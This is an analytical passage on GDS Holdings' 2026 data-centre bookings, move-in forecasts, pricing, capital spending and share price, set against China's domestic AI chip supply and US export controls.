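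This claim was firmer than the one he made in March, but it covered a fairly small amount of capacity. In August GDS forecast 235 MW of net move-in for 2026. If that is split evenly between GPUs and CPUs, as Huang guessed, GPUs would take up roughly 120 MW over the whole year, less than the single 152 MW order of early 2025. Chinese chipmakers could supply enough chips to fill that space and still fall far short of what the country's AI companies want.

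Newman expects move-in to more than double in 2027, mostly in the second half of the year, and Huang guessed that the GPU share would be "a little bit higher". GDS's customers would then need chips for at least 235 MW of GPU space.

Huang's wording in August was also less confident than his figures. When Yang Liu of Morgan Stanley asked about late GPUs, Huang said domestic supply was catching up but "took a while in the last couple of quarters", a period that includes the months just after he had told investors that supply was more certain. Fifteen months earlier, in May 2025, he had expected Chinese chips to catch up within twelve months if imports ran into trouble.

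As a second reason not to worry, he told Liu that AI was also increasing demand for traditional cloud computing, where he saw no supply problem. Some of his confidence about orders therefore had little to do with AI chips.

GDS changed its measure of move-in twice during the year, so its forecasts are easy to misread.

| Call | Measure | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gross area | 80,000 to 90,000 sq m |
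| May | Net area | Somewhat over 70,000 sq m |
| August | Net power | 235 MW |

GDS probably did not change its forecast for the year by much, even though the May figure is lower. Gross move-in counts all the space that customers start using, and net move-in subtracts the space they give up. The May and August figures are both net, and together they imply about 3.4 kW per square metre, which is plausible for a mix of AI and ordinary cloud halls.

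The timing within the year did change. In May, Newman expected about 40,000 of the 70,000 square metres to come in the second half. By August, GDS had recorded 145 MW in the first half and expected only 90 MW in the second. Some customers probably moved in earlier than planned, which is a mildly good sign for chip supply, though Newman attributed the pattern to the timing of bookings in 2025.

### From 500 MW to 1 GW

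GDS had booked 340 MW for the year by the May call. Huang presented a three-year plan to add 500 to 800 MW a year at a total cost of RMB 30 billion to RMB 50 billion. In August he reported bookings of 470 MW for the first half, a record, and doubled the 2026 target to 1 GW. GDS would have to book another 530 MW by December to reach it.

Edison Lee of Jefferies asked the reason for the new target. Huang said the largest customers kept raising their capital spending and preferred GDS for its market position and access to capital. He did not mention chips in that answer. The new target was a third of Newman's March estimate of the whole Chinese market, and the old target had been a sixth of it. Either the market had grown sharply in five months or GDS was taking business from competitors.

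At RMB 20 million per megawatt, 1 GW costs about RMB 20 billion to build. Meeting the new target of 1 GW a year for three years would therefore cost about RMB 60 billion, more than the top of the range Huang gave in May.

It is unclear what became of the 500 MW of MOUs that Huang had expected to turn into contracts within two quarters. GDS booked about 270 MW between the March call and the end of June. Even if all of it came from the MOUs, only a little over half of the 500 MW had become binding by then. Two and a half months of the two quarters remained.

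On the next two calls, Huang and Newman gave no total for MOUs and reported reservations instead. By August, bookings and reservations for the year came to about 1,070 MW, above the 700 MW of orders and MOUs in March. The demand behind the MOUs seems to have persisted, but some of it may have become reservations instead of binding orders.

Huang responded to such doubts by saying that customers had so far exercised all their reservations. The figures from May and August are consistent with this. In May, bookings and reservations together exceeded 1 GW, which implies more than 660 MW of reservations. By August, reservations were 600 MW and bookings had risen by 130 MW, as would happen if customers had turned some reservations into orders. However, reservations would also have fallen if a customer had let one lapse, and the totals are rounded.

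The record also covers fairly small amounts of capacity. GDS booked roughly 770 MW from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, and much of that must have been first orders. It expected more than 1 GW of new reservations in 2026 alone. Customers who took up a second phase while their budgets were growing may be slower to take up a much larger one.

Prices suggest weaker demand than bookings do. In March Huang told Jiang there was a high chance that Chinese prices would eventually follow American ones, which he said had doubled or tripled from about $60 per kilowatt five years earlier. But he called prices "pretty stable" in May and described them as stable again in August. Newman expected GDS's revenue per square metre to fall by about 3% over 2026 and perhaps by as much again in 2027, partly because of old contracts and cheaper locations. If customers were struggling to find halls, GDS should have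 been able to charge more. Competitors probably still have enough space or land to keep prices down.

GDS can accept flat prices because its costs have fallen. Newman said in May that building a kilowatt of capacity cost about 15% less than three years earlier. Huang credited the size of the new projects, which lets suppliers charge less, and changes in AI data centre design.

### Training, inference and the new markets

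Jonathan Atkin of RBC asked in March what kind of AI work the new orders were for. Huang said training was still a key driver because China was a couple of years behind the United States and catching up. He said companies with large language models had also begun to order space for inference, which explained the growth in GDS's established markets. He told Zhao that 65% to 70% of demand would go to the new markets and the rest to the established ones.

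GDS's own orders were more evenly spread. The new markets accounted for just over 400 MW (about 57%) of the 700 MW of orders and MOUs by March, and for around half of bookings in the first half of the year.

The land figures also suggest strong demand near the big cities. In March GDS held powered land for 700 MW in its established markets. Newman said that by August customers had booked or reserved all but a small amount of the land there. If the about 235 MW booked in those markets in the first half all came from the 700 MW, customers had reserved most of the other 465 MW, which would be up to three-quarters of all GDS's reservations.

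Inference may therefore have grown faster than Huang expected. But customers may also have reserved this land early because they know GDS will struggle to get more, and some of them will use it for ordinary cloud services. GDS can't keep selling at an even split for long, since nearly all of its 3 GW of uncommitted capacity is in the new markets.

Huang's even split between GPUs and CPUs describes the processors going into halls in 2026, mostly on orders from 2025 or earlier, whereas the 65% to 70% describes where customers want new space. Large models use GPUs for both training and inference, so the GPU share doesn't show how much of either GDS hosts. Huang also expected AI to bring in 60% to 70% of new business in 2026, which fits his guess that the GPU share would rise as customers filled those halls.

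By August Huang was linking demand to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. He said China's technology giants and "emerging AI leaders" were driving their adoption, and that this had caused a "structural upgrade" in demand for computing power. Jiang had suggested in March that agents were multiplying the text that models process by ten or even twenty. Agents also use ordinary servers to run programs and search for information, which may be one reason Huang saw AI and traditional cloud growing together.

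Huang said GDS had just started to build relationships with the smaller AI companies, and that a few hyperscale customers brought in most of its new business. In May, he said GDS would consider high-quality companies that rent out GPUs if the returns and risks were acceptable. His account of Chinese demand largely describes what three big companies plan to spend.

Huang expects China to follow the United States by a couple of years, with customers planning single-site clusters of a gigawatt. In March he said western China had about 30 GW of power available for future growth, which he called limited. At Newman's figure of 3 GW a year, that power would last a decade, so it would run short soon only if demand grew as fast as Huang expects.

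He also described government approval as an advantage for GDS. In March he said local governments judged a data-centre company by its record, its finances and whether it already had customers. In August he said officials favoured market leaders when they allocated power, and that this had helped GDS expand its land holdings quickly over the previous 18 months. This is plausible, but state-owned telecom companies can meet the same tests. Liu had heard in May that they were bidding aggressively in some places, but Huang dismissed these cases as one-off deals.

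### Building faster than customers move in

GDS published its third-quarter results on 25 November. Sean reports that it had 191,930 square metres under construction, more than two and a half times as much as a year earlier, and that customers had committed to 91.3% of it, leaving about 17,000 square metres without a customer. Customers were using 81.2% of the finished space, up from 79.2% in June. Newman expected this to fall back into the 70s, presumably because GDS would open new halls faster than customers could fill them.

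In March Newman thought a capital spending forecast of RMB 9 billion was adequate and did not expect to change it. He raised it to RMB 10 billion in August and cut it to RMB 8.5 billion in November. These figures cover only what GDS pays during the year. In November that was about RMB 3.5 billion less than the value of the building work.

GDS says the cut reflects the timing of payments and that it is still building for customers who have already signed. Sean accepts that demand is not the problem but calls move-in the "stuck step" that keeps suppliers waiting for their money. The cut could instead mean that GDS is short of money or that its customers are running late.

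GDS is unlikely to run short of money, since it had nearly RMB 20 billion in cash in August. There is also no clear sign of a new delay, because GDS has assumed the same average move-in period since March. But that average doesn't show how many customers already have chips for the halls GDS will deliver in 2027.

The wait already shows in profits. METROHK reports that GDS's gross profit fell 2% in the third quarter although revenue rose 10%, and that the company lost RMB 5.5 million after earning RMB 712 million a year earlier. The earlier profit probably included a large gain from listing the REIT that quarter, so the comparison exaggerates the decline. Higher power costs also hurt margins at GDS and VNET.

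The Japanese brokerage Daiwa responded by cutting its target for GDS's Hong Kong shares to HK$20, according to 中金在线's *大行评级｜大和：下调万国数据目标价至20港元，重申“买入”评级* (2026). It kept its "buy" rating and became more positive about the company's earnings prospects. Investors may still have to wait for those earnings, because on GDS's usual schedule the last of the 2026 orders might not generate full revenue until late 2028, even without delays.

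### What the fall in the shares reflects

GDS's US-listed shares lost almost two-thirds of their value between the August results and late autumn. 24/7 Wall St. listed them at $12.46 in a session when they fell 9.6% and the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, fell 4.1%. One session isn't enough to tell how much of GDS's larger drop came from news about the company and how much from its shares being more volatile.

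Investors had also turned against data-centre companies more widely, so DayOne paused its IPO. Insider Monkey's *GDS Holdings Boasts Record Bookings but Faces Geopolitical Pressure* says few parts of the market are as volatile as data centres, but ranks GDS eighth on a list of promising data-centre shares for 2027.

GDS's stake in DayOne also makes its share price poor evidence about whether Chinese customers can get chips. At DayOne's March valuation, the stake was worth $11 per US-listed GDS share, which would be most of the $12.46 share price. Investors either valued the Chinese business at very little or no longer believed the DayOne valuation, and the second is at least as likely after the stalled IPO and the new US rule.

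### Outside evidence on chips

Chinese chipmakers' results support Huang's claim that domestic supply is growing. Zhang reports strong third quarters at leading makers of AI and memory chips, and says developers are working on software that makes Chinese alternatives easier to use. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's leading memory-chip maker, had revenue of 118.71 billion yuan, about seven times that of a year earlier. Its chief executive attributed the increase to more production capacity and faster output at its factories.

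He also credited higher prices during a memory shortage that began in 2025, so revenue grew more than output. The shortage matters for AI because processors need a lot of fast memory. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced kind, high-bandwidth memory, to China since December 2024. Chinese companies could therefore make more processors and still struggle to complete enough AI servers. The account comes from a state-run newspaper that has reason to stress self-sufficiency, and the memory maker's sales do not measure how many AI processors reached GDS's customers.

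VNET sells to the same kind of customer as GDS, and its results are consistent with chips arriving at a reasonable rate. Its third-quarter revenue rose 14.8%, mainly because of its wholesale business, which leases large blocks of space, according to Telecompaper's *Vnet revenues jump nearly 15% in Q3*. At the end of September, wholesale customers were using 797 MW of the 1,127 MW VNET had in service. These totals don't show whether the other 330 MW is all in new halls that customers are filling on schedule or whether some of it is waiting for chips.

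The part of Huang's March argument that relied on US policy had weakened by November, when the new rule on remote access took effect. GDS's forecast for 2026 did not depend on imports, so tighter controls should not reduce that year's move-in much. But companies that bring work back to China from abroad would compete for the domestic chips that GDS's customers need in 2027.
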